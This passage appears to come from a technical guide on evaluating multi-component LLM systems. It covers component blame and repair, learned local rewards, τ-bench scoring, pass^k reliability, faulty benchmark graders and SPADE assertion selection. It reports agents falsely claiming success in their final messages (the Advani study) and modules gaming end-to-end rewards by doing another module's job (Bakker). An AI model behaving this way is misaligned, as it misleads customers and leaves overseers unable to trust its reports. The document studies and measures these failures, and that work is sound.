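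The way they ranked the models probably contributed too. A run stopped at its first serious error, so later stages were scored only on the runs that reached them, which were probably the easier ones. Sharma and colleagues warn about this bias. Some of the models they ranked best may therefore not have been the best. On the hardest requests, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a perfect record at component selection, but only one of its runs had got that far.

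Other evidence is more favourable to choosing models stage by stage. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) reports that end-to-end performance is "often monotonic in per-module performance", meaning that a better component usually gives a better system. Its method, LLMSelector, uses an LLM to estimate how well each model performs in each role. The resulting mixtures beat using one model throughout by 5% to 70%. Non-monotonic error therefore seems to be a risk to check for rather than the normal result of an upgrade.

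### Repairing the component with the most blame

In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) found that, in one case, a common kind of repair did harm when applied to the component that contributed most to the system's failures and had better results elsewhere. They used the retail tasks in τ-bench and a workflow with the same four model calls as the refund assistant.

#### How they measured blame

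Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a reference output for every component on every task. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each component's actual output with the reference and gave it a severity s from 0 to 0.99. The failure index for a run adds these up over the four components:

F = −Σ log(1 − sᵢ)

Lower scores are better. The logarithm makes severe errors count for much more than moderate ones. A severity of 0.5 adds about 0.7, while 0.95 adds about 3.

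F measures how close the outputs are to another model's, not whether the customer got the right result. It does track behaviour to some extent. When GPT-4o mini ran the workflow, F averaged 1.87 on test tasks where the agent's first tool matched the reference and 4.69 on tasks where it didn't.

Yoon and Kim measured each component's blame by replacing its output with the reference, rerunning the later components and recording how far F fell. Over 500 tasks, the average fall was 1.018 for the router, 0.817 for the planner, 0.589 for the reply writer and 0.357 for the query rewriter. Part of each fall is automatic, because replacing a component's output with the reference should remove almost all of that component's own severity. The router also had the largest fall with two other models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Scout, and on a small set of airline tasks.

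#### What the repairs did

To repair one component, Yoon and Kim added five correction examples to its prompt and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Each example showed an input, the component's wrong output and the reference output. They chose the most severe mistakes from the 500 diagnosis tasks and tested the repair on separate tasks.

| Model | Test tasks | Change in F, router repaired | Change in F, rewriter repaired | Runs with the reference tool: no repair | Router repaired | Rewriter repaired |
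|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 111 | +0.243 | −0.191 | 42 | 37 | 49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49 | +0.683 | −0.659 | 22 | 12 | 22 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 111 | −0.013 | −0.402 | 47 | not reported | 59 |

The best-supported finding is the difference between the two repairs. For GPT-4o mini, its p-value was 0.008 after Holm's correction, which makes the test stricter to account for multiple comparisons. The harm from repairing the router, compared with no repair, also remained significant after correction (p = 0.036).

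The benefit from repairing the rewriter was no longer statistically significant after its p-value rose from 0.043 to 0.086, and the equivalent comparison was not significant for the other two models either. The paper's claim in its abstract that this repair "reliably improves outcomes" is stronger than the figures support.

The results for the other models are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Qwen3-32B showed the largest harm (uncorrected p < 0.001), but its correction examples came from GPT-4o mini's mistakes, and Qwen3-32B may not have made the same ones. With Llama 4 Scout, repairing the router did no harm, and the difference between the two repairs was not significant (p = 0.059 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.177 after).

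Two other repairs to the router made almost no difference. Yoon and Kim had GPT-5 rewrite its instructions, which changed F by −0.014, and ran the router on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also had an effect near zero. However, inserting the reference output directly lowered F by 2.007 for GPT-4o mini and 1.795 for Llama 4 Scout. The router was a good place to improve the system, but the correction examples did not improve it.

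#### Does co-adaptation explain the harm?

Yoon and Kim suggest that later components adapt to the typical outputs of earlier ones, including their mistakes, so correcting a mistake disrupts the components that adapted to it. They call this the "Linguistic Contract", and it resembles the entanglement in the captioning system. To measure it, they supply reference outputs to the components before the router and compare two versions of the run, one where the router runs again on this cleaner input and one where it keeps its old output. If rerunning the router lowers F by more than a small threshold, they count it as a "compensator" on that task.

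The router was a compensator on 98.2% of tasks with GPT-4o mini, 96.0% with Qwen3-32B and none with Llama 4 Scout. The router repair harmed only the two models with high rates. But this pattern covers only three models, and the measure is hard to interpret. Any competent router should do better when its input is cleaner, so such an improvement is weak evidence that the system depends on mistakes. Yoon and Kim call the support preliminary and say that an independent measure is needed.

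The large gain from inserting the reference output also fits the hypothesis poorly. If the reply writer depended on the router's mistakes, perfect router output should have disturbed it too. Yoon and Kim reply that direct replacement avoids the disruption that examples in a prompt cause. A simpler explanation is that the examples made the router worse. With GPT-4o mini it chose the reference tool in 37 runs instead of 42, and with Qwen3-32B in 12 instead of 22. On this reading, the study doesn't show that improving a component damaged the system, because the attempt to improve the router failed.

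The choice of examples may have contributed. They came from the diagnosis tasks, where GPT-4o mini's first tool matched the reference 97.6% of the time. In the test tasks the match rate was only 37.8%, so the examples may have been poor preparation for tasks where choosing the wrong tool was common.

The experiment is also limited to one workflow in one domain, and to the first action in each task, although a real τ-bench conversation runs over many turns. Yoon and Kim expect the same pattern in longer conversations but have not tested it. The safest lesson is that finding the component at fault and checking a repair need separate tests. A developer who finds that the router causes most failures still has to try the proposed change on whole runs, for instance by replaying failed runs with it.

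### Local scores that predict the final result

All these cases involve a component score that was designed without reference to the rest of the system. It is possible to build one that takes the rest into account. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, train a local reward for each component, a score that should rank its outputs by how well the whole system does with them. If r is the local reward, R the final score, x the input and y₁ and y₂ two possible outputs of the component, the reward is aligned when

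r(x, y₁) ≥ r(x, y₂) implies E[R | y₁] ≥ E[R | y₂]

E[R | y] is the average final score when the component outputs y and the later components run as usual.

To train a reward for the refund assistant's query rewriter, the developer takes a customer's message and samples two rewrites, one that mentions the undamaged lamp and one that doesn't. They run the planner, router and reply writer several times on each and check the refunds. If the rewrite that mentions the lamp leads to the right amount more often, it is marked as preferred. The developer then trains a small language model on many such pairs to give preferred rewrites higher scores. The trained model can score new rewrites without running the other components.

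OPTIMAS uses these rewards to tune a system one component at a time. It picks a component at random and searches for a prompt, setting or set of model weights that raises the local reward. It keeps the change only if the final score also rises on a small validation set, and then updates the rewards with fresh samples.

#### What the rewards achieved

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues tested OPTIMAS on five systems, including ones for product recommendation, medical questions and code generation, and it improved all five. The largest gain was in the system for questions that require several documents, where F1 rose from 33.8 to 50.5. DSPy, a prompt optimiser, also improved that system but lowered product-recommendation accuracy from 21.2% to 18.2%.

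The paper reports that OPTIMAS achieves an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best baseline. For two of the five systems, however, the baseline used is not the strongest alternative in the paper's own results. Comparing OPTIMAS with the strongest alternative for all five, including the untuned system, gives an average gain of about 10.6%.

The rewards also did better than an LLM judge at predicting which of two outputs would lead to the better final result. They were right 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% on the medical questions to 91% on code. GPT-4o, with 20 examples in its prompt, was right 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. This is a reason for caution about using a general-purpose judge for component metrics, although a current model might do better. The result is consistent with LLMSelector's success with LLM estimates, because choosing a model for a role only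 requires the estimates to be right on average over many outputs.

In one of the paper's smaller experiments, which resembles the retriever upgrade at the start of this section, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues varied the number of passages a retriever returned. Going from the top 10 passages to the top 25 can't lower recall, because the 25 include the 10. Yet the final score fell from 0.365 to 0.347, and the learned local reward fell from 0.612 to 0.512. The reward wasn't a perfect guide to the final score, since the reward peaked at 5 passages and the score at 10, but the differences between those two settings were tiny.

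#### When the alignment holds

A local reward is only valid for the system that produced its training pairs. If the planner changes, a rewrite that worked well may stop working, so OPTIMAS has to update the rewards after every accepted change. It also keeps each change small, because the rewards are unreliable for outputs unlike those in the training pairs. It still needs full runs for the check on the validation set, about 300 on the recommendation system and 2,000 on the multi-document questions.

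Even when these conditions hold, OPTIMAS is mathematically guaranteed only to reach a point where no change to one component alone would help. That guarantee also requires some further assumptions, such as a single best setting for each component given the others. Changing two components together might still improve the system, and the shop's retriever upgrade could be an example. OPTIMAS would reject the upgrade because accuracy falls to 65.4%, so it would never test whether the upgrade and a revised answer writer together could beat 69%.

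Scoring everything by the final result creates a different problem, because a component can raise the score by doing another component's job. Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, studied this in systems trained end to end with reinforcement learning. One component was supposed to split a question into sub-questions for a separate solver, but learned to put the answer in them. When Bakker added a penalty that held it to its role, 86% of the apparent gain from training disappeared. In another system, a component that should have answered from retrieved passages relied on the model's memory instead. The final score revealed neither shortcut, so component checks remain useful even when the final score rises.

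#### Testing the parts separately

*FlowCompile* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach that requires less testing. It aims to choose a model and a reasoning-length limit for each component so that the workflow is both accurate and fast. One of its workflows has about a million possible combinations, and fully testing each combination takes about ten minutes.

FlowCompile tests the components instead. It first runs the workflow with a strong model, GPT-5, and records each component's inputs and outputs. An LLM judge keeps the examples that were well executed and contributed to a correct final answer. FlowCompile uses these as a test set for each component and measures the accuracy and speed of every setting on it. For the workflow with a million combinations, it tested 240 component settings in about an hour on 32 high-end processors.

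FlowCompile then combines the component accuracies using simple rules. It multiplies them for steps in sequence. For parallel attempts where one success is enough, it uses 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, and for a second attempt after a failure, it uses p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂. These formulas assume that errors are independent, which they often aren't. Li and colleagues accept this because they only need to rank the good combinations correctly, not predict their exact accuracy.

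They checked the order in two ways. First, they ran every combination in full in two restricted sets of 252 and 80, and the ones FlowCompile had selected were close to the best measured trade-offs between accuracy and speed. Second, they measured 20 selected combinations on each of four benchmarks and compared the results with the predictions. FlowCompile ordered pairs correctly by accuracy 90% of the time on average, and 81% of the time on the hardest benchmark, a set of mathematics problems. Its accuracy-first choices ran 3.4 times as fast on average as the same workflow with the largest model throughout, at nearly the same accuracy.

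FlowCompile was tested under much easier conditions than those in the chip-design study, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. All its models came from the Qwen3 family, so their outputs were probably similar in style and format. FlowCompile also tests every model on the same recorded inputs, which avoids the bias from comparing only surviving runs. But a strong model produced those inputs, so the tests don't show how a component copes with the mistakes of a weaker model earlier in the workflow. The method covers only workflows, not agents.

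FlowCompile's rules also assume that non-monotonic error doesn't occur. In every formula, raising a component's accuracy never lowers the system accuracy, so a shop relying on these rules would approve the retriever upgrade. The rules can shorten the list of candidates, but the shop would still need to run the upgraded retriever and the answer writer together to discover the fall to 65.4%.

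## What final-result tests show and what they miss

Comparing two versions of a system by running each in full only helps if someone can tell which runs ended correctly. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used outcome check for customer service.

### How τ-bench scores a run

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a policy document and tools that read or change the company's database. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The policy allows one return or one exchange per order. Under its instructions, the customer must ask how much each option saves and choose the one that saves more. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so only one final state of the database is correct.

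The score for a run is

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the target and 0 otherwise. The other factor, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can look up records in any order and phrase its replies however it likes, but it fails if it changes anything else in the database.

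This kind of test measures what the customer gets, so a wrong payment fails even if the reply is fluent. It doesn't depend on the steps the system takes, so the same test cases still work after a developer merges two components or replaces a workflow with an agent. Comparing databases also takes little compute and needs no LLM judge. To make sure each task had only one right outcome, Yao and colleagues revised the customers' instructions repeatedly, ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked the tasks with low success rates for ambiguities.

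A score of 1 may not mean that the agent succeeded, because an agent can reach the right state without getting the confirmation that the policy requires.

### One bit per run

However long a run takes, an outcome check reduces it to a pass or a fail. Small differences between versions therefore take a lot of runs to detect. For success rates p₁ and p₂, the standard approximation for the number of runs per version is

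n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 80% and 77%, this gives 7.85 × 0.3371 / 0.0009, or about 2,900 runs per version. At four model calls per run, the refund assistant would need more than 23,000 calls for the comparison. A drop from 80% to 70% needs only about 290 runs per version.

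Testing both versions on the same requests usually reduces the number of requests needed, because some requests are hard for both. If the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.5, the number falls to about 1,500, with each request run once per version. Repeating a few requests many times is a poor substitute for testing more requests if the aim is to predict performance on new ones. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) had 55 runs of each model on its longest tasks, but these came from only 11 simulated environments. It estimates that treating the runs as independent would have made the margins of error about half as wide as they should be.

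A single pass/fail result can hide which part of a task an agent got wrong. APIFlow-Bench gives agents a broken software workflow to repair, and a run passes only if the system ends in the right state and the agent reports the right answer. On the longest tasks, excluding those that no model passed, 77% of failed runs reached the right state and went wrong only in the final report. A developer who saw only the overall result might try to fix the wrong part of the system. The two checks can be recorded separately with no extra work, as can τ-bench's r_action and r_output.

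### Whether a success will repeat

Two measures take account of the variation between runs. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a test case with success probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

and a benchmark averages these over its test cases.

Since p is unknown, testers estimate both measures from repeated runs. Suppose the refund assistant handles the lamp request ten times and refunds the right amount in six. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. In 20 of them all three runs succeed, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%. In 4 of them all three fail, so the estimate of pass@3 is 116/120, or 97%. With c successes in n runs, the general formulas are

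pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Simply cubing the observed 60% would give 22% for pass^3, and this shortcut gives too high an answer on average.

The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether someone can discard the failed attempts. A programmer with a good test suite can generate ten solutions and keep one that works, so pass@k is informative. A shop issuing refunds can't make several attempts and keep the best one, so pass^k is more useful. A gap between the two measures shows that the model can solve some tasks but not consistently. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, however, that pass@k doesn't predict how well the model would perform after further training.

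Recent models still show a large gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, including partial refunds, and checked the final state of the records. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, but it succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5% of tasks (pass^20). Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of runs. It completed 89.4% of tasks at least once (pass@20) but only 10.9% all 20 times.

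The Opus 5 result is better than its 66.5% average may suggest. If the model had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would pass all 20 runs on about 0.03% of them. The average must instead combine many tasks that it almost always completes with others that it completes sometimes or never. A shop could automate the kinds of request that the model handles reliably and send the rest to staff. It should still be cautious, because a task passed in all 20 runs could have a true failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

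Two systems with the same average can also differ greatly in reliability. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing tasks, reports these values of pass^k over eight runs:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 60% | 50% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 17% | 7% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 tie on a single run, but only GLM-5.2 has tasks that it passes every time. Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern across 19 models. The models' scores for succeeding at least once in five runs spanned 7 percentage points, while their scores for succeeding all five times spanned 44.

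### When the check is wrong

An outcome check can reject good work. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, runs hidden tests on the code an agent writes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the 138.

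The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required one particular implementation. In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would crash the tests. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

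The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. If no model could pass those tasks legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. Faulty tests also reward memorisation, since a model trained on the original fix may produce the right function name even though the task doesn't mention it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

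Checks can also accept work that is wrong or missing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them evaluated outcomes. On SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing a single task. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that returned empty responses scored 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o.

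The empty agent did well because some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, as does doing nothing. The refund assistant's tests could have the same flaw. If a customer asks for a refund after the deadline, the correct outcome is no payment, so an assistant that crashes on startup would pass. Requiring a reply that explains the refusal would fix this.

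Some answer keys are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy was significantly higher on the remaining tasks. A team that relied on all 50 could have spent time trying to fix behaviour that was already correct.

Developers can catch many of these faults by testing a check before using it to evaluate a system. Wan and colleagues required each of their graders to reject a run that did nothing, accept the reference solution, and reject a version of that solution with corrupted evidence. For the lamp request, this could mean submitting no payment, then the correct $40, then the mistaken $80. Even after these trials, a reviewer who tried to fool the graders found six ways to do so, all due to coding errors.

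### Failures with no answer key

Real customer requests don't come with a target state as test cases do. Once the refund assistant is in service, nobody has written down that the lamp customer should get $40. Error logs are little help, since Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended without an error after valid changes to the records.

The system's own messages are unreliable too. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of these, 1,730 failed the outcome check. In 36% of the failures, the agent claimed success in its last message, which Advani calls a "false success". In 44%, the agent reported a problem or handed over to a person, and the rest were ambiguous.

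False successes made up just under half of failures on airline and retail tasks but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also act on the system and see whether a fix worked. This suggests that independent confirmation helps, although telecom was the only domain of this kind. By model, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to infer that an action must have worked instead of checking.

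Advani identified these claims by searching the last message for phrases such as "has been processed", and human reviewers agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time. This method would also label the lamp run a false success, even though its reply describes the payment accurately. The category therefore includes both false claims that an action happened and accurate reports of a wrong action.

#### How well judges spot false success

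One way to catch false successes is to have an LLM judge read each trace and estimate whether the task succeeded. Advani measured how well this works using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

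Suppose a judge gives three false successes suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two genuine successes scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The false success has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a false and a genuine success, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

None of the judges came close to that. Advani tried five models with five prompts each, including one with a checklist and one that told the judge to review the conversation turn by turn. The best result was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message removed. The same judge scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, which the agent never had. Judges tended to treat confident language as evidence of completion, and they rated honest admissions of failure as more suspicious than false claims of success.

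All five judges are older models, and a current model may do better. They also had only the trace to read. A judge with access to the payment records could check whether a refund exists, which is a different and easier task.

A much simpler method did better. Advani trained small classifiers on word patterns in labelled runs, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that were not in the training data. The paper reports that when each method flags 10% of runs for human review, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the precision figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of its sample but only 7% of the classifier's. Flagging 10% of the judge's sample could therefore catch at most about 22% of them. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.64 is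 better evidence.

Half the runs the classifier flagged at the 10% level were false alarms. It also learns the vocabulary of one domain, and its AUROC fell to 0.69 or lower when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. Around 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain recovered most of the loss. A team would therefore still have to find some of its silent failures by hand before it could train a classifier to detect others.

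### Generating test scenarios

Another option is to anticipate more of what customers will ask and write the answer keys before launch. Bhagat, Shastry and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compound AI Systems through Behaviors, Not Benchmarks*, automate much of this for systems that answer questions from documents. They borrow a format from behaviour-driven development, a software practice in which a team describes what the user should experience before testing the code. For the refund assistant, a specification might be:

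- **Scenario:** partial damage
- **Given:** an order contains two identical items
- **When:** the customer reports that one is damaged
- **Then:** the assistant refunds the price of one item

Bhagat and colleagues give GPT-4o a description of the system and ask for 300 such specifications. An algorithm then selects 30, one at a time, favouring those that cover new documents and differ most from the ones already chosen. The team then drops any that the documents can't support, which usually leaves 10 to 15.

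The second phase turns each specification into questions with answers. The software retrieves relevant documents, links those that mention the same people or things, and follows the links to form chains of five documents. GPT-4o uses each chain to write a conversation of seven questions with expected answers. Each specification gets ten conversations, or 70 questions. Further model calls correct and filter the questions, and people then check that each one can be answered and matches its specification.

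The paper's main claim is that this method reveals failure rates twice as high as those on human-written datasets. The size of the difference depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Generated questions | Human-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| One celebrity scenario, against the whole human-written dataset | 63.2% | 24.6% |
| Celebrity questions from the same documents | 32.2% | 22.3% |
| Sports questions from the same documents | 44.0% | 32.2% |

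The first row compares a difficult scenario with an average over easy and difficult questions, so it is weak evidence about the method. The other two rows are fairer comparisons, because both sets of questions draw on the same documents and people graded the answers. They show failure rates about 40% higher, not twice as high, though in one of the four celebrity scenarios the human-written questions were harder.

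A higher failure rate also doesn't prove that a test is better. Bhagat and colleagues include questions with several valid answers among their failure types, so some of those failures may be faults in the questions. Before human verification, annotators judged about one in five generated answers incorrect. The method's main advantage is that it links each failure to a named scenario, such as flight times across time zones, which a developer can act on more easily than a lower average.

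Generating tests for systems that take actions is harder, because the answer key must contain exact values. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) generates scenarios from tool descriptions alone. Each scenario includes the expected tool calls and invented tool results, so no live system is needed. The method produced 337 scenarios for seven sets of tools, and an LLM judge gave the tool calls an average score of 0.91 out of 1. The most common fault was a wrong value in a tool call. For example, a refund test might list $80 as the expected payment when the customer is owed $40, so an assistant that refunded the correct amount would fail.

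## Generating assertions from prompt histories and labelled outputs

An assertion can check a reply to a real customer without a reference answer, but someone first has to decide what to check, and developers rarely know in advance how a model will fail. If they ask a model for a list of checks, they tend to get too many. A few versions of a prompt can yield more than 50 assertions, including duplicates and some that reject good outputs.

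*SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented this as a new problem. Its method generates candidate assertions from a prompt's history, then uses a small sample of labelled outputs to choose among them. Some later methods generate checks from a single prompt, and others combine the checks into a score instead of selecting a few.

### What prompt edits reveal

When a model makes a mistake during testing, developers often add an instruction to the prompt. If the refund assistant's reply writer once left out the amount, its prompt may now contain "State the amount refunded". The model can still ignore the instruction, so its replies are worth checking against it.

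SPADE compares each version of a prompt with the one before and records which sentences the developer added or removed. For the reply writer, an invented history might look like this:

| Version | Edit | Type of edit | Possible assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Added "Tell the customer what happened to their refund." | Inclusion | The reply reports the result |
| 2 | Added "Keep the reply short." | Quality | The reply is short |
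| 3 | Changed "short" to "under 80 words" | Quantity | The reply has fewer than 80 words |
| 4 | Added "State the amount refunded. Apologise for any damage." | Inclusion | The reply has an amount and an apology |
| 5 | Added "Never include card details." | Exclusion | The reply has no card number |

Shankar and colleagues derived the types by studying 19 real pipelines collected from users of LangChain, a company that makes tools for building LLM applications. Each pipeline had three to 11 prompt versions, and the tasks ranged from summarising workouts to tutoring in statistics. Two of the researchers sorted the prompt edits into categories, which they revised four times.

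About 35% of the labels the researchers assigned to prompt edits were structural, such as a required format or clearer wording. The other 65% concerned content, such as steps to follow, new data, quantities, things to include or leave out, and qualities like a friendly tone. Developers in different fields edited their prompts in similar ways, and many of the edits translated directly into checks. GPT-4 also sorted the edits fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 against the researchers' labels.

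### From an edit to a Python function

SPADE uses GPT-4 to write the assertions in two steps, because GPT-4 left out checks that clearly followed from the edits when asked for code straight away. GPT-4 first uses the categories to describe the criteria for each edit in plain English. It then turns the criteria into Python functions, some of which query a model.

A vague criterion produces several functions. For "concise", GPT-4 might write one that allows at most three sentences, another that allows at most 25 words, and a third that asks a model whether the reply is concise.

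SPADE examines every prompt edit, not just the final prompt, for two reasons. Developers sometimes delete an instruction to save money but still expect the same behaviour. GPT-4 is also more likely to overlook a requirement when it reads a long prompt all at once.

In November 2023 the team released an early version of the generator, which people ran on their own prompts more than 2,000 times. Most runs used a single prompt version, and the average run produced 3.3 assertions. Nobody clicked the thumbs-down button, but this is weak evidence of quality, since users downloaded the assertions in only 48 runs. (They could also copy the code from the screen, which the team didn't track.)

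The team did find one fault in how GPT-4 handled instructions such as "avoid unrelated ideas". It wrote functions that searched the reply for words like "unrelated". A reply can be off topic without containing that word, so such a function would pass almost everything.

### Choosing a set of assertions

To filter the candidates, a developer labels some outputs as good or bad. A set of assertions flags an output if at least one assertion in the set does. Two rates then describe the set:

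coverage = bad outputs flagged ÷ all bad outputs

false failure rate = good outputs flagged ÷ all good outputs

The selection problem is to find the smallest set with coverage of at least α and a false failure rate of at most τ.

The limit τ has to apply to the whole set because false failures accumulate. The set's false failure rate is at least the highest rate of any single assertion and can be as high as the sum of all the rates. For example, 67 independent assertions that each flag 3% of good outputs would together flag 87% of them.

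#### Why the problem is hard

Suppose α is 100% and τ is zero. No assertion that flags a good output can be in the set, so the task is to find the fewest remaining assertions that together flag every bad output. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Trying every combination is impractical because 50 candidates have about 10¹⁵ subsets.

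Shankar and colleagues therefore write the problem as an integer linear program, a standard form for which good solvers exist. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if assertion j flags output i and 0 if it doesn't, and let xⱼ be 1 if the set includes assertion j. The program is

minimise Σⱼ xⱼ

subject to

- uᵢ ≤ Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ for every bad output i
- Σᵢ uᵢ ≥ α × (number of bad outputs)
- zᵢ ≥ aᵢⱼxⱼ for every good output i and every assertion j
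- Σᵢ zᵢ ≤ τ × (number of good outputs)

where every variable is 0 or 1. The variable uᵢ can be 1 only if a selected assertion flags bad output i, so the u's count the failures caught. The variable zᵢ must be 1 if any selected assertion flags good output i, so the z's count the false alarms. With an average of about 75 labelled outputs per pipeline, a standard solver took less than a second on each of the team's nine test pipelines.

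#### An example with ten replies

Take ten labelled replies from the reply writer, of which replies 1 to 6 are good and replies 7 to 10 are bad. There are four candidate assertions:

| Assertion | Good replies flagged | Bad replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A: contains a dollar sign | 3 | 7, 8, 9 |
| B: contains the word "sorry" | 5 | 9, 10 |
| C: has no four digits in a row from the customer's card | none | none |
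| D: does not contain the full card number | none | none |

Replies 3 and 5 are false alarms because reply 3 spells out "forty dollars" and reply 5 says "we apologise". We set α to 60% and τ to 25%, as Shankar and colleagues did.

A developer who tested the assertions one at a time would keep all four, since each flags at most one of the six good replies (17%). But A and B flag different good replies, so the full set has a false failure rate of 33%, which is over the limit. The integer program selects only A, which flags three of the four bad replies (75%) and one of the six good ones.

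This solution leaves out both card checks because none of the labelled replies exposed a card number, although these could be the most important checks for a shop.

### Keeping checks for failures the sample lacks

SPADE addresses this with subsumption. One assertion subsumes another if it flags every output that the other flags. In the example, C subsumes D, because any reply with the full card number also has four of its digits in a row. D therefore adds nothing once C is in the set. A does not subsume C, so a set without C could miss a kind of failure that C catches.

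The second version of the program keeps the limits on coverage and false failures but changes the objective to

minimise |F′| + |G|

where F′ is the selected set and G contains the assertions that it neither includes nor subsumes. Among the sets that satisfy both limits, the totals are:

| Selected | Left out and not subsumed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| A, C | B | 2 + 1 = 3 |
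| A, D | B, C | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| A, C, D | B | 3 + 1 = 4 |

The program now selects A and C. It keeps the stricter card check, drops the redundant one, and still excludes B because of the false alarms.

However, the objective does not reward adding an assertion that subsumes no others. Adding one raises |F′| by one and lowers |G| by one, so the total stays the same. If D had not been a candidate, A alone and A with C would both score 3, and a solver could return either. This does not appear to have caused trouble in the evaluation, since the reported sets leave out no such assertions. A team that builds its own version should still break such ties in favour of the larger set.

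Subsumption is also hard to establish for functions that call a model. SPADE gives GPT-4 all the functions and asks for a list of pairs where one subsumes the other. It then rejects any pair for which the labelled outputs contain a counterexample. Two of the researchers checked the results and found that an average of 82% of the pairs were right, ranging from 68% to 90% across pipelines. A wrong pair can lead SPADE to remove a useful check, which is worse than missing a pair and keeping a duplicate.

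### How well SPADE worked

The evaluation covered nine pipelines that wrote things like code reviews, marketing emails and outfit suggestions. Each had about 75 labelled outputs, of which nearly half were bad. Using every candidate was useless, because in each pipeline at least one assertion flagged everything. Shankar and colleagues therefore compared SPADE with a simple filter that keeps any assertion whose own false failure rate is at most 25%. The rates below are averages over the nine pipelines, worked out from their results:

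| Method | Assertions kept, of 416 | Coverage | False failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | 235 | 99.7% | 31.6% |
| SPADE, coverage only | 18 | 75.1% | 12.2% |
| SPADE with subsumption | 168 | 92.7% | 10.3% |

The paper reports that SPADE with subsumption reduces the number of assertions by 14% and false failures by 21%, but these are differences in percentage points. The average share of candidates kept fell from 55.6% to 42.0%, and the false failure rate fell from 31.6% to 10.3%, a relative drop of about two thirds. The drop in false failures came from five pipelines, and the rate was the same in the other four.

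The assertions that the coverage-only version selects depend heavily on the sample. For the email pipeline, it selected a single assertion, which looked for phrases such as "reach out" that invite the customer to contact the company. This assertion flagged all 55 bad emails and none of the 43 good ones, but it would not detect a wrong price.

These figures probably overstate SPADE's performance, because the researchers measured the rates on the same outputs they used to select the assertions. A false failure rate below 25% was therefore guaranteed. The researchers also labelled the outputs themselves for eight of the nine pipelines, and used ChatGPT to generate the inputs for six of those eight.

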